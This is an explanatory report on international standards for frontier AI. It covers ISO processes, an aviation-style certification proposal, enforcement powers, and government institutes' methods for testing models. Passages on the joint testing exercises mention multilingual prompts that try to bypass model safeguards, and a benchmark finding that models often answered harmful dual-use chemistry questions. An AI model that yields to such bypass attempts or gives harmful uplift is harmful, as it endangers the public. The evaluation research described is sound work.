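# International standards for frontier AI: testing, disclosure, security and chip accounting, and who enforces them

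## What a standard is, and who makes companies follow it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Laws often identify these models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. A few companies build frontier models and people almost everywhere use them, so researchers, governments and the companies themselves have proposed governing them through shared technical standards.

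A standard is a written specification of what to do or what to measure, detailed enough that someone else can check whether a company followed it. For example, the safety standard for household appliances limits how much current may leak to the casing of an electric kettle and describes how to measure it, so any competent laboratory can run the test. "Kettles should be safe" is a principle, which a laboratory can't test because it doesn't specify what to measure. Lawyers tend to use "standard" in the opposite sense, for open-ended tests such as good faith, as *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) points out.

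Conformity assessment means checking whether the kettle meets the standard, by testing, inspection, audit or certification. A regulator is a public authority with legal power to demand information, inspect and penalise. A government laboratory that tests kettles but cannot order a shop to stop selling one is not a regulator. In Europe, the CE mark on the kettle signals that it meets the safety, health and environmental requirements for sale there, and national regulators punish violations.

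Best practice is the weakest of these, because it is published guidance that no formal standards body has adopted and no law requires. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, works on such guidance.

### From a text to a change in behaviour

For the kettle, a body writes the standard, a law or contract then refers to it, someone checks the product, and someone can impose a penalty. Some standards work without the last three steps. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019), an early and influential argument for AI standards, separates "network" standards from "enforced" ones. Wi-Fi is a network standard. Manufacturers follow it out of self-interest, because a device that ignores it can't connect to anything. A pollution limit is an enforced standard. Each factory saves money by ignoring the limit whatever the other factories do, as in a prisoner's dilemma, so the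 standard fails unless some institution changes the incentives.

Most safety standards for frontier models would need enforcement. A developer that delays a release for a month of testing bears the losses from the delay, while much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. A company does have its own reasons to stop thieves from copying its model, but its incentives conflict with safety standards often enough that writing a standard would do little by itself to make companies follow it.

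National law is the most direct way to supply the missing incentive to follow standards. Regulations in many countries cite ISO and IEC standards and make them compulsory. Buyers can also require compliance. The US Department of Defense names standards in its requests for proposals, writes them into contracts and measures contractors against them, and large companies do much the same with their suppliers. Mueller and Yoo note that a firm accused of negligence in court may point to a widely accepted standard as evidence that it took reasonable care, and that the US Federal Trade Commission can pursue firms that deceive the public about what they do.

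Trade law puts some pressure on countries to adopt international standards. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade does not require member states to regulate a product, but those that do must use the international standard where an effective and appropriate one exists. They may depart from it for urgent reasons of safety or national security. The agreement covers only products and the processes tied to them, so Cihon concluded that it could not spread standards for fundamental AI research. Commercial pressure may be stronger. When one large market makes a standard compulsory, multinational companies often comply everywhere to keep their costs down, then lobby other governments to impose it on their competitors. DuPont did this after the United States restricted ozone-depleting chemicals.

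The best evidence in Cihon's report of how far a standard can spread without compulsion is ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management. By 2017 it had more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries, though certifying a single facility could cost more than $100,000. Firms paid partly to improve their standing with environmental regulators, so the state had some influence even on voluntary adoption. Cihon concluded that the standard spread decent practice among middling firms but did not solve the larger environmental problems.

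### How the formal bodies write a standard

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and the IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) are private associations of national standards organisations, one per country. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) counted 39 participating members and 31 published standards for the two bodies' joint committee on AI, SC 42. The ITU (the International Telecommunication Union) is a United Nations agency and more exposed to politics. Fort reports complaints that its loose procedures let through poor or politically motivated proposals, and says that some major US companies left. Fort considered ISO and the IEC more promising for AI standards.

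Under the 2026 edition of the ISO/IEC procedural rules, a new project needs the approval of two-thirds of the participating members who vote, and four or five of them (depending on the committee's size) must also commit experts to the work. Those experts write a working draft. ISO describes them as independent, not as national delegates, though national bodies comment and vote at the later stages. The whole committee then has at least eight weeks to comment on the draft before it goes to a twelve-week vote. If it needs technical changes after that, it usually goes to a final six-week vote. In both votes, the draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

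Between the votes the committee works by consensus, meaning general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders decide whether opposition is sustained. If it is, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but the objectors have no veto. In an example from Mueller and Yoo, civil society groups make up 15 per cent of the participants and most of them object to a proposal. The body can still find consensus if nearly everyone else agrees and it has made a genuine effort to meet the objections. Large companies can pay specialists to work only on standards and most charities cannot, so civil society groups are probably the ones more likely to be overruled.

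This process takes years. At their default lengths, the comment period and ballots add up to 38 weeks for a project that goes through every stage, not counting time spent debating the text. A project is cancelled automatically if it has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, though it may get one extension of up to 12 months. Under those limits, a project registered in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, could have stayed in draft until November 2025, or until November 2026 with the extension. Once a standard is published, committees typically revise it every five years, according to Fort, although they may start sooner.

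A committee can publish a Technical Specification more quickly, while a subject is still developing, or a Publicly Available Specification when the market urgently needs one. Both may contain requirements. But a committee that moves early risks choosing the wrong approach. In the 1980s ISO designed a full architecture for computer networks, called OSI, before anyone had much experience of what worked. Many governments backed it, but the internet was built on protocols from a rival body, the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose engineers preferred to approve protocols that already ran. Tests for dangerous abilities in AI models are at a similarly early stage, and a committee that standardized one now might choose a bad one.

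### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001 is the formal standard that comes closest to AI governance. ISO describes it as the first international standard to set requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can apply it.

An auditor checks every year that the organisation runs this system as documented. The certificate covers only the management system, and the auditor does not test any AI product. *ISO 42001 AI management system*, a guide from Modulos, which sells compliance services, acknowledges that a certified organisation can still ship a weak model. The guide also says that a working management system makes serious failures less likely, which is plausible, though Modulos has an interest in saying so.

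Checking the model itself would be harder than checking the office, because an AI model can pass certification and then respond differently to a prompt that nobody tried, whereas a kettle that passes its test will keep behaving the same way.

The certifiers are also supervised. The British Standards Institution (BSI) sells audits against ISO/IEC 42001, and its *ISO/IEC 42001* page says it was the first certifier that UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body, accredited for this work. A companion standard sets rules for certifiers, and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* lists procedures for surveillance audits and for suspending or withdrawing a certificate. Withdrawal is the heaviest penalty in the scheme. A company that loses its certificate may lose some customers, but it can keep its model on the market unless a law or contract requires the certificate.

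### What a standard for frontier models could cover

Evaluation is the most discussed area. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. A standard could specify the test method, including how much effort testers must put into bringing out the model's full ability (elicitation). Without an agreed method, two laboratories can test the same model and report different dangers.

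A disclosure standard would specify what a developer tells the public or a government, and when. It might cover test results, serious incidents and the developer's safety framework, which is its published policy on the risks it tests for and what it will do when its models reach given levels of capability.

Laboratory security mostly means protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model, with or without the developer's safeguards. A security standard would specify how strong an attacker the laboratory must be able to withstand.

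Chip accounting means keeping and checking a record of how many AI chips exist, who holds them and where they are. Training a frontier model takes a great many chips, so governments could use a reliable record to identify who has enough to train one.

ISO/IEC 42001 bears on the first three only indirectly, by requiring an organisation to have procedures, and on chip accounting hardly at all.

### The argument over AI standards

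Cihon argued for international AI standards in 2019 because countries that wanted an AI industry might compete for it with lax rules, and no global institution existed to stop them. Standards bodies already existed, had experience turning expert disagreement into agreed text, and could give rival laboratories partial but credible knowledge of one another's practices. Cihon acknowledged that the market does less to spread a standard the further the practice is from anything a customer buys, and safety in basic research is about as far from that as a practice can be. Cihon also noticed that the leading AI laboratories most worried about risk were missing from the standards committees, and urged them to join.

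By 2024 several governments had set up AI safety institutes, which employed technical staff and tested models. Fort proposed that these institutes help write the standards, and compared three groupings. A group of the states that had signed the Seoul Declaration, a May 2024 statement on AI safety, would be quick and expert but have limited legitimacy in other countries. Adding China would suit standards that build trust, such as incident response plans. Working through ISO and the IEC would include the most countries, but it would be the slowest option and have the least AI expertise. Fort conceded that most of the institutes would need wider mandates even to write standards. Enforcement would be a separate step, left to the governments that chose to make the standards binding.

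The more recent dispute is about how much standards can do that laws cannot. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, that AI governance needs "ISO-like interoperability protocols" as well as laws. They object that the same system may count as low-risk in one country and high-risk in another, so its developer repeats the paperwork for each. They propose attaching a machine-readable label to each system, with fixed fields for its purpose, measures of bias, energy use, the origin of its data, known limitations and its status under various laws. Each regulator would apply its own thresholds to the same label.

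They answer two objections. The first is that standards lag behind the technology. Their reply is that a label can come in versions, with a stable core and extensions that change more often. The second is that standards favour large incumbents. Their reply is that differing national rules already do so, and that one reusable file would be cheaper for a small firm. Both replies are reasonable but incomplete.

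Wasi and colleagues acknowledge a harder problem. A cryptographic signature proves that nobody altered the file after the developer signed it, but not that the developer ran a fair test. They therefore want independent auditors to re-run the evaluations on the same data, but a shared file format does not give auditors the right to do that. Their favourite precedent, the software bill of materials, has a similar gap. This machine-readable list of a program's components spread in the United States without a new treaty, but it needed an executive order and government purchasing rules.

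Mueller and Yoo go further and prefer private, voluntary standards to conventional regulation, as the best of several imperfect options. They argue that regulators are slow; European lawmakers had to rework their draft AI Act when ChatGPT appeared. They also argue that regulators lack expertise and cannot afford to hire it, since new AI PhDs earn as much as $800,000 in industry. The International Chamber of Commerce's policy paper *AI governance and standards* (2025) likewise favours international, market-driven standards as a remedy for fragmented national rules, but presents them as a support for government oversight.

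The argument from expertise is strong, but the argument from speed is weaker. ISO and the IEC allow three or four years to develop a standard, and Mueller and Yoo accept that private bodies recreate many of the delays they were meant to avoid. The most obvious worry is that companies will ignore a voluntary standard when it costs them money. To prevent this, Mueller and Yoo rely on reputation, existing liability law and the threat of regulation. That threat works only if the government can tell when companies are falling short, which requires people who understand the models and some way to examine them. Those are much of what a regulator would need.

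*The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) argues that standards should state acceptable levels of risk and measure them against real-world alternatives rather than against zero risk. That is sensible for a medical system, because the alternative is a doctor who also makes mistakes. The comparison is much harder to make for a model that might help someone build a weapon, and a committee of engineers has no special right to decide how much risk the public should tolerate.

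### What enforcement takes

Whoever enforces a standard against a frontier developer needs five things:

- A legal right of access. An inspector can buy a kettle in a shop. Unreleased models, training records and security arrangements are inside the company, and without a legal right the inspector sees what the company chooses to show.
- Technical skill. A weak tester will fail to bring out a dangerous ability and report that the model lacks it.
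- Authority to judge a result inadequate. A test produces a score, and someone has to be entitled to rule that the score is not good enough.
- Power to compel a change, for example by ordering a fix, delaying a release or imposing a fine large enough to matter.
- Independence from the company judged. A certifier whose client pays the bill, and can take its business elsewhere, is in an awkward position.

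None of the five can replace another. A testing institute with excellent staff may have no right to enter a company's premises, and a ministry may have every legal power but no one who can run the test.

An international body normally has none of the five inside a country unless the state grants them. ISO, for example, can publish a standard for laboratory security but has no right to enter a laboratory. A treaty can change this, but only for the states that sign it and only to the extent they agree. This is the basis for the claim that a standard for frontier models binds a company only where a national regulator has the access, skill and legal power to apply it. The main rival explanations for why companies comply are pressure from customers and insurers and fear of embarrassment. The claim would be in doubt if those pressures alone led a developer to hold back a profitable model because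 it had failed a standard that no government could enforce.

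## Civil aviation: international rules enforced by national authorities

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, has set international standards for civil aviation since the 1940s, but it cannot ground aircraft. National authorities, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, license pilots, certify aircraft, inspect airlines and stop them flying if necessary. Several proposals for governing AI copy this arrangement because it lets states share one set of standards while each keeps control of the inspectors who enter its companies.

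### How ICAO sets a standard

Fifty-two states signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation in Chicago on 7 December 1944. Its first article recognises each state's complete sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. An airline therefore needs permission to fly into another country, and that country can attach conditions. ICAO's standards get most of their force from this control over entry.

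ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, in 19 annexes to the Convention and six sets of procedures. Specialist panels draft a new standard, states comment on it, and ICAO's 36-state Council adopts it. This usually takes about two years, compared with the three or four that ISO allows. According to ICAO's *International Standards and Recommended Practices*, the standard then takes effect unless a majority of member states register disapproval.

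A state can still opt out. It must notify ICAO of any difference between its own practice and the standard (within sixty days, if the standard is an amendment), and ICAO cannot refuse. But the Convention obliges states to recognise one another's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates only where the issuing state's requirements meet the ICAO minimum, so a state that files a serious difference gives every other state a reason to turn its aircraft away. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) notes that China's aviation law contains the same condition.

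### How ICAO audits national authorities

Rising numbers of accidents in the late 1980s and 1990s led ICAO to start auditing its members in 1999. Its auditors examine the national authority and leave the airlines to that authority. They look for eight "critical elements", which ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* sets out in full:

1. Primary legislation: an aviation law that, among other things, gives inspectors access to aircraft, facilities, staff and records.
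2. Operating regulations: detailed national rules that match the annexes.
3. State system and functions: an authority with enough staff and money, and with guidance for its staff on conflicts of interest.
4. Qualified technical personnel: minimum qualifications and continuing training for the people who do the checking.
5. Technical guidance and tools: up-to-date manuals, equipment and transport for inspectors, and guidance for the industry.
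6. Licensing and certification: checks on people and companies before they start to fly, repair or build anything.
7. Surveillance: continuing inspection afterwards, including inspection of anyone who does the authority's work on its behalf.
8. Resolution of safety issues: getting problems fixed on time, by enforcement if necessary.

This list covers most of what an AI regulator would need, including the right of access (the first element), skill (the fourth) and the power to compel a change (the eighth). Independence from the industry gets much less attention.

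The audit produces a score called effective implementation, which is the percentage of questions applicable to a country that it answers satisfactorily, as judged by the auditors. For the audits of 2022 to 2024, ICAO used a list of 790 questions, each belonging to one critical element. Every question counts equally, so an out-of-date procedure can lower a country's score as much as a shortage of inspectors. ICAO therefore also calculates a separate score from the questions that matter most to safety in operation.

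The world average reached 69 per cent in 2025, ICAO reported in July 2026. Individual states vary a great deal. South Africa's preliminary score of 95.12 per cent in April 2026 put it eighth in the world, according to the law firm Deneys, and Omobola, in the Nigerian newspaper *Vanguard*, reported that Nigeria had gone from 70.23 to 91.45 per cent after a validation visit the same year. The regional averages at the end of 2024 show where authorities struggle:

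| ICAO region | Primary legislation (%) | Resolution of safety issues (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Europe and North Atlantic | 84.5 | 70.5 |
| South America | 78.3 | 63.9 |
| Middle East | 83.7 | 60.9 |
| Asia and Pacific | 69.0 | 57.1 |
| North and Central America, Caribbean | 74.5 | 56.6 |
| Eastern and Southern Africa | 73.5 | 37.6 |
| Western and Central Africa | 82.6 | 35.7 |

Western and Central African states have aviation laws nearly as complete as Europe's, but score only about half as high on resolving safety issues. Worldwide, the average score for the first five elements rose by 9.6 points between 2014 and 2024, while the average for resolving safety issues rose by only two. States can copy a law from a model text in a year or so, but they need much longer to build an authority that can make an airline spend money. They will probably also have AI laws well before they have regulators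 able to enforce them.

The audits also go out of date. In 2025 the programme carried out 20 activities and postponed seven, according to ICAO's audit newsletter, *Insight* (2026). Even if all 20 had been full audits, ICAO would need almost ten years at that pace to visit every member. Auditors recorded 2,862 new findings that year and closed 985. The official who runs the programme sees a clear need to explore an expiry date for old results. Six members, including Somalia and Yemen, have never been audited.

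For the worst failings, ICAO publishes a "significant safety concern", which the industry calls a red flag. ICAO (2025) told its assembly that nine were open at the end of 2024, against six countries: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. A red flag does not ground a country's airlines. Russia had less to lose from the flag than most countries would, because its airlines had already lost access to American and European airspace in 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine.

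It is hard to say how many accidents the audits have prevented. Fatal accidents have fallen since 1999 while traffic has grown, but ICAO attributes part of the decline to better technology and other safety measures.

### How a bad rating costs airlines money

The FAA makes ICAO's standards a condition of doing business in the United States. After a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990, the FAA began assessing whether other countries' authorities followed those standards. It rates countries, not individual airlines. Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, a Category 1 country oversees its airlines to ICAO standards and a Category 2 country does not, for example because it lacks the necessary laws or trained inspectors.

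Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer surveillance, but they cannot add or change any. Those that do not yet fly there cannot start unless they hire an aircraft and crew from an approved carrier. Category 2 airlines also lose codeshares, in which a US airline sells seats on a partner's flight under its own flight number. The rating does not apply to a foreign airline's domestic flights or its flights to third countries, according to the FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022).

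For example, Huttler, Mullick and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Pillsbury, trace India's 2014 downgrade to 2009, when FAA assessors worried that India had too few qualified inspectors. India narrowly avoided a downgrade then by announcing it would hire many more, but several of the posts stayed empty. India's aviation authority filled the gap with inspectors on loan from the airlines, which raised doubts about their objectivity. The authority had estimated it needed 928 staff, but had filled only 400 of those posts by 2014, according to the trade magazine AviTrader (2015).

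ICAO's auditors found several failings in India in 2012. According to a minister's statement to the upper house of India's parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2014), FAA auditors visited in September 2013 and returned in December to check what India had fixed. The FAA moved India to Category 2 on 31 January 2014.

United and American Airlines ended their codeshares with Jet Airways, then one of the two Indian airlines flying to the United States. The other, Air India, had to delay putting new Boeing aircraft on its New York, Newark and Chicago routes. Singapore stepped up its own inspections of Indian aircraft. The FAA had not found either airline unsafe. The penalty fell on companies that could not fix the problem themselves but had every reason to press the government to fix it. India regained Category 1 on 8 April 2015, a little over 14 months after losing it, according to the U.S. Department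 of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Foxx Announces Improved Aviation Safety Rating for India* (2015).

Thailand took almost ten years to regain Category 1, the FAA's top safety rating. The FAA downgraded it in 2015 over a shortage of technical officers and problems with certifying the transport of hazardous goods, according to Shepardson (2025), in *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating*. ICAO had put a red flag on the country that June and removed it in October 2017, according to *Thailand red flag lifted*, by the Thai regulator, CAAT. The FAA restored Category 1 only on 22 April 2025, after a reassessment that included 36 findings for Thailand to correct, according to CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade*.

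Thailand may have felt less urgency because the downgrade did it less harm. Thai Airways no longer flew to the United States, and more than 35 million foreign tourists still visited Thailand in 2024. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit the prediction that a market-access penalty works best on a country that does a lot of business in that market.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified a Boeing aircraft with a fatal flaw, even though it is one of the best-funded aviation regulators in the world and has every legal power it needs over the company.

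For decades the FAA had let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees were judging Boeing's compliance on the FAA's behalf, supervised by a few dozen FAA staff.

The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the aircraft was climbing too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move the tail surface about four times as far as in the original design. The FAA staff who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about the change. In a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those staff.

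A faulty sensor reading set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the 737 MAX might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in the same way, killing 157 people. China grounded the 737 MAX the next day, the European Union the day after that, and the FAA a day later.

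In 2020, after an investigation, the US House transportation committee blamed Boeing's concealment, conflicts of interest among the employees who worked on the FAA's behalf, and FAA managers who had overruled their own engineers at Boeing's urging. Congress responded that December with a law that requires the FAA to approve the individuals who do this work and forbids companies to pressure them.

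ICAO's standards already required states to supervise anyone who does the authority's work, and ICAO reminds states that they remain responsible for whatever they delegate. The FAA delegated so much because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than the FAA's did. An AI regulator would have a bigger version of this problem because of the salaries it would have to match to hire experts. A regulator that lets a developer's staff run the tests needs enough experts of its own to notice when the results are wrong.

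### The proposal to certify countries

Trager and colleagues propose a version of this regime for AI. Most of the twelve authors were academics, and two were at Microsoft. Their proposal covers only civilian AI because they expect military arms control to be slower and harder.

Under a plan by Trager and colleagues, the leading AI states would first set up their own licensing systems, then help other states build similar ones. A group of states would next found an International AI Organization, which would work with national regulators to write minimum standards for data centres, AI companies and the regulators themselves. The process would start with a global summit, with agreement on the structure within six months.

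The new organisation would then certify jurisdictions. Like an ICAO auditor, it would check whether a country had put the standards into law and whether its regulator could reliably enforce them. It would not certify companies or models, although a small state without its own experts could ask it to monitor companies there.

In one version of the standards, each country's regulator would issue three kinds of licence. The first would cover developing and deploying any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example 10²⁴ FLOP, which several models had passed by 2023. The company would have to tell the regulator in advance about the data, hardware and training procedure, and either the company or a third party would evaluate the risks. The second licence would cover the companies that train these models, and they would have to show that their systems were secure. The third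 would cover data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Their operators would have to account for every chip they bought and refuse to rent computing power to unlicensed companies.

The penalty would be trade restrictions. Participating states would ban imports of products whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to it. Trager and colleagues add an optional clause requiring a state to write these restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Punishing a rule-breaker normally takes political effort, which each state would rather leave to the others. With the clause, the restrictions would apply by default unless states acted to prevent it. Trager and colleagues concede that this version would be harder to launch, and that the departure of one large market might make it collapse.

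The scheme's main attraction is secrecy. American officials would inspect American laboratories and Chinese officials would inspect Chinese ones, so neither government would have to let a rival's experts near its best models. That would be much harder to avoid under a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends its own inspectors to nuclear sites. Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties tied to trade are more likely than other treaties to achieve their intended effects.

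### Where the analogy is weak

Frontier AI has few developers, nearly all of them in the United States and China. An AI regime could therefore cover most frontier training if two regulators did their jobs well, whereas ICAO relies on 193 authorities of very uneven quality. But the regime would also depend almost entirely on the two states that are hardest to punish.

The FAA could put pressure on India because Indian airlines wanted American passengers more than America needed Indian airlines. The new organisation would have less power over the United States, because its other members depend on American AI. If it refused to certify the United States, every other member would have to ban products built with American AI, including much of the software that its own companies use. Few governments would do it, and Washington could threaten to withhold chips from those that did. China has a large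 domestic market and its own models, so a similar ban would probably hurt it less than it would hurt a small exporting country.

Trager and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, observing that the great powers want roughly the same things from aviation and nuclear safeguards but have partly divergent interests in AI. Some governments might use the monitoring to learn about their rivals' most advanced companies. For this reason, Trager and colleagues are unsure whether the organisation should belong to the United Nations.

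A trade ban also protects people less in AI than in aviation. When the FAA keeps out a badly supervised airline, Americans at home are safe from its aircraft. A ban on imports from an uncertified country would not protect anyone from a pathogen that someone there designed with AI, or from a model whose weights anyone can download. It would only be a way to pressure that country's government. The ban would also be difficult to apply, because customs officers cannot stop software at a port. Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to evolve before they worked well on software.

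AI also changes faster than aircraft do. An airliner design stays in service for decades, so a standard that takes two years to adopt is still useful. AI developers release new models every few months or faster, and often change them after release. ICAO-style standards could still cover things that change slowly, such as an inspector's right of access or a regulator's staffing, while national regulators updated the tests.

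The most serious weakness in the analogy is that AI safety has no settled science. Aviation engineers know how metal fatigues and how often an engine fails, and investigators have worked out the causes of thousands of crashes. ICAO's auditors can therefore check whether a state follows known good practice. Nobody yet knows which tests reliably show that a frontier model is safe. An organisation that certified AI regulators today could check that they had laws, staff and procedures, but it couldn't tell whether those procedures worked.

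Finance has two more precedents, neither of which needed a treaty. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. It evaluates countries on 11 practical outcomes as well as on their laws, and it publishes "grey" and "black" lists of those that fall short, which makes banks elsewhere wary of doing business there. The Basel Committee writes standards for how much capital banks must hold, and national banking regulators enforce them. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends both as models for AI, responding to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who called for a US-led standards body. The article wrongly dates the Basel Committee to the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis. Central bank governors founded it in 1974, and it wrote a later set of rules, Basel III, in response to the crisis. Both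 bodies have been much gentler with large states than with small ones. In 2016 the Task Force's evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible grade for its rules on who owns companies, but the Task Force put it on neither list. The United States also missed the agreed date of January 2023 for the last part of Basel III, and no one penalised it.

The 737 MAX is the best example of foreign regulators disciplining the country where a product is made. China and the European Union grounded the American aircraft while the FAA was still defending it, and the FAA followed within two days. European regulators then did their own review before they let it fly again. They could do this because they had their own engineers and legal power over their own airspace. A government that wanted to keep an American or Chinese AI model out of its market would need the same two things. It would also have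 to act on test results, whereas the regulators in 2019 had two crashes as evidence.

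## Shared methods for testing models: the network of government AI institutes

Unlike aviation, AI has no settled science of safety, and governments have only begun to agree on how to test models. They do much of this work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are government institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Union. In July 2026 the members completed their first shared guidance on testing, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026).

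### Why two careful tests can disagree

Suppose two of these institutes each give the same model 100 tasks to test how well it can break into computer networks. One reports a success rate of 42 per cent and the other 50 per cent.

Chance alone could explain the gap. If the institutes chose their tasks separately, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of the error that comes from using a limited sample of tasks) is

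√(0.42 × 0.58 / 100 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 100) ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 percentage points. Luck would produce a gap of 8 points or more about a quarter of the time, even if the model did equally well in both institutes' hands. Each institute would need about 300 tasks before an 8-point gap stood out from the noise.

Sharing tasks makes the institutes' results easier to compare. Suppose both institutes use the same 100 tasks, and the model solves 12 of them only in the second institute's test and 4 only in the first's. The gap is still 8 points, but the standard error drops to about 4 because neither institute can have drawn an easier set. Luck is now a less likely explanation, and the most likely one is a difference in how the institutes ran the test. The second may have written clearer instructions, let the model reason for longer or given it more attempts. For example, a model that solves a task one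 time in five has an 89 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries.

If a law required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 45 per cent, the developer would need them according to one institute and not according to the other. An evaluation standard would have to settle seven things to prevent this:

- The risk. Testing whether a model knows chemistry is different from testing whether it can help a beginner make a poison.
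- The tasks. They must be hard enough to separate one model from another, and the model must not have seen the answers in training.
- Elicitation. A tester who writes poor prompts will underestimate the model, so a standard could set a minimum effort.
- Tools and attempts. Scores depend on whether the model can search the internet or run code, and on how many tries it gets.
- Scoring. Someone has to decide what counts as success, who or what marks the answers, and whether the average or the worst result matters.
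- Uncertainty. A score of 42 per cent on 100 tasks has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.
- Reporting. Another tester should be able to repeat the work from the published account.

Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, set four aims for testing standards: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. A result is internally valid if it is true of the test itself and not an accident of, for example, how the questions were phrased. It is externally valid if it also holds outside the test. A test is reproducible if it gives consistent results when repeated with the same data and code, and portable if another organisation can run it easily. No standard for any of this existed at the time. The paper also warned that a rigid standard could do harm, because benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) become less reliable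 as their contents leak into training data.

### A chemistry test from aim to result

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, released the DualChem benchmark in October 2026. Scale worked on it with the US government's AI testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The centre was called CAISI until autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

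According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's researchers built a benchmark to test how models handle chemistry questions that have both harmless and harmful uses, and how much a novice could gain from the answers. Earlier benchmarks had concentrated on openly harmful requests. For this one, experts put together 600 questions that were more ambiguous, on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train their models on them.

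It then tested about 30 frontier models. They generally got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67 per cent. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. Even when a model identified a harmful use for a question, it usually answered, and it was no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

With 600 questions, the margin of error on the top score is only about 4 points, but inferring risk from that score is less reliable. Scale's researchers were interested in "uplift", or how much a model adds to what a person could already do. NAAIMES treats measuring uplift as a separate kind of study, which compares people who use the model with a baseline such as an internet search. A model could answer two-thirds of the questions correctly and still add little for someone with a good textbook. NIST has only recently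 started to write guidance on measuring uplift. It opened a first draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment in November ("SI" stands for super intelligence).

### The joint tests

Governments founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, they renamed it and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the British technology ministry's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

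The members had run three joint tests by then. In the pilot, in November 2024, they tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. They used two software platforms, Moonshot from Singapore and Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models. The tests covered academic knowledge, performance in several languages and the model's tendency to invent facts about a text it was given. Members kept notes on their methods to see how differences in method affected the results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published lessons about procedure and did not pass judgement on Llama.

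Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, on whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. The network presented it in Paris in February 2025, in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Members tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the safeguards. The safeguards worked better in some languages, and against some types of harm, than in others. Members also used an AI model to grade the answers, and its reliability varied too when they compared its grades with those of human reviewers.

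The third exercise, in July 2025, was about agents, AI systems that plan, use tools and carry out tasks. Members tested for fraud, cyber attacks and leaks of sensitive information, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. As in the earlier exercises, the members mainly wanted to improve their testing methods.

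*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) does not list the United States among the participants in the second exercise, and UK AISI does not list it for the third. Most frontier developers are American, and most of the rest are in China, which does not belong to the network. The first two exercises also avoided the problem of access because they used models with public weights, which anyone can test without the developer's permission.

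The business magazine Raconteur reported that OpenAI and Anthropic let AISI test their models but complained that British and American government testers used different methods. The complaint is fair, although a company can also use it as an excuse when it dislikes a result.

### What the July 2026 guidance contains

The network (NAAIMES) finished its guidance on automated evaluations in time for a meeting in Seoul. In these evaluations, software scores the answers, and that software is often another AI model. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, meaning testers outside the company that built the model, who use existing benchmarks.

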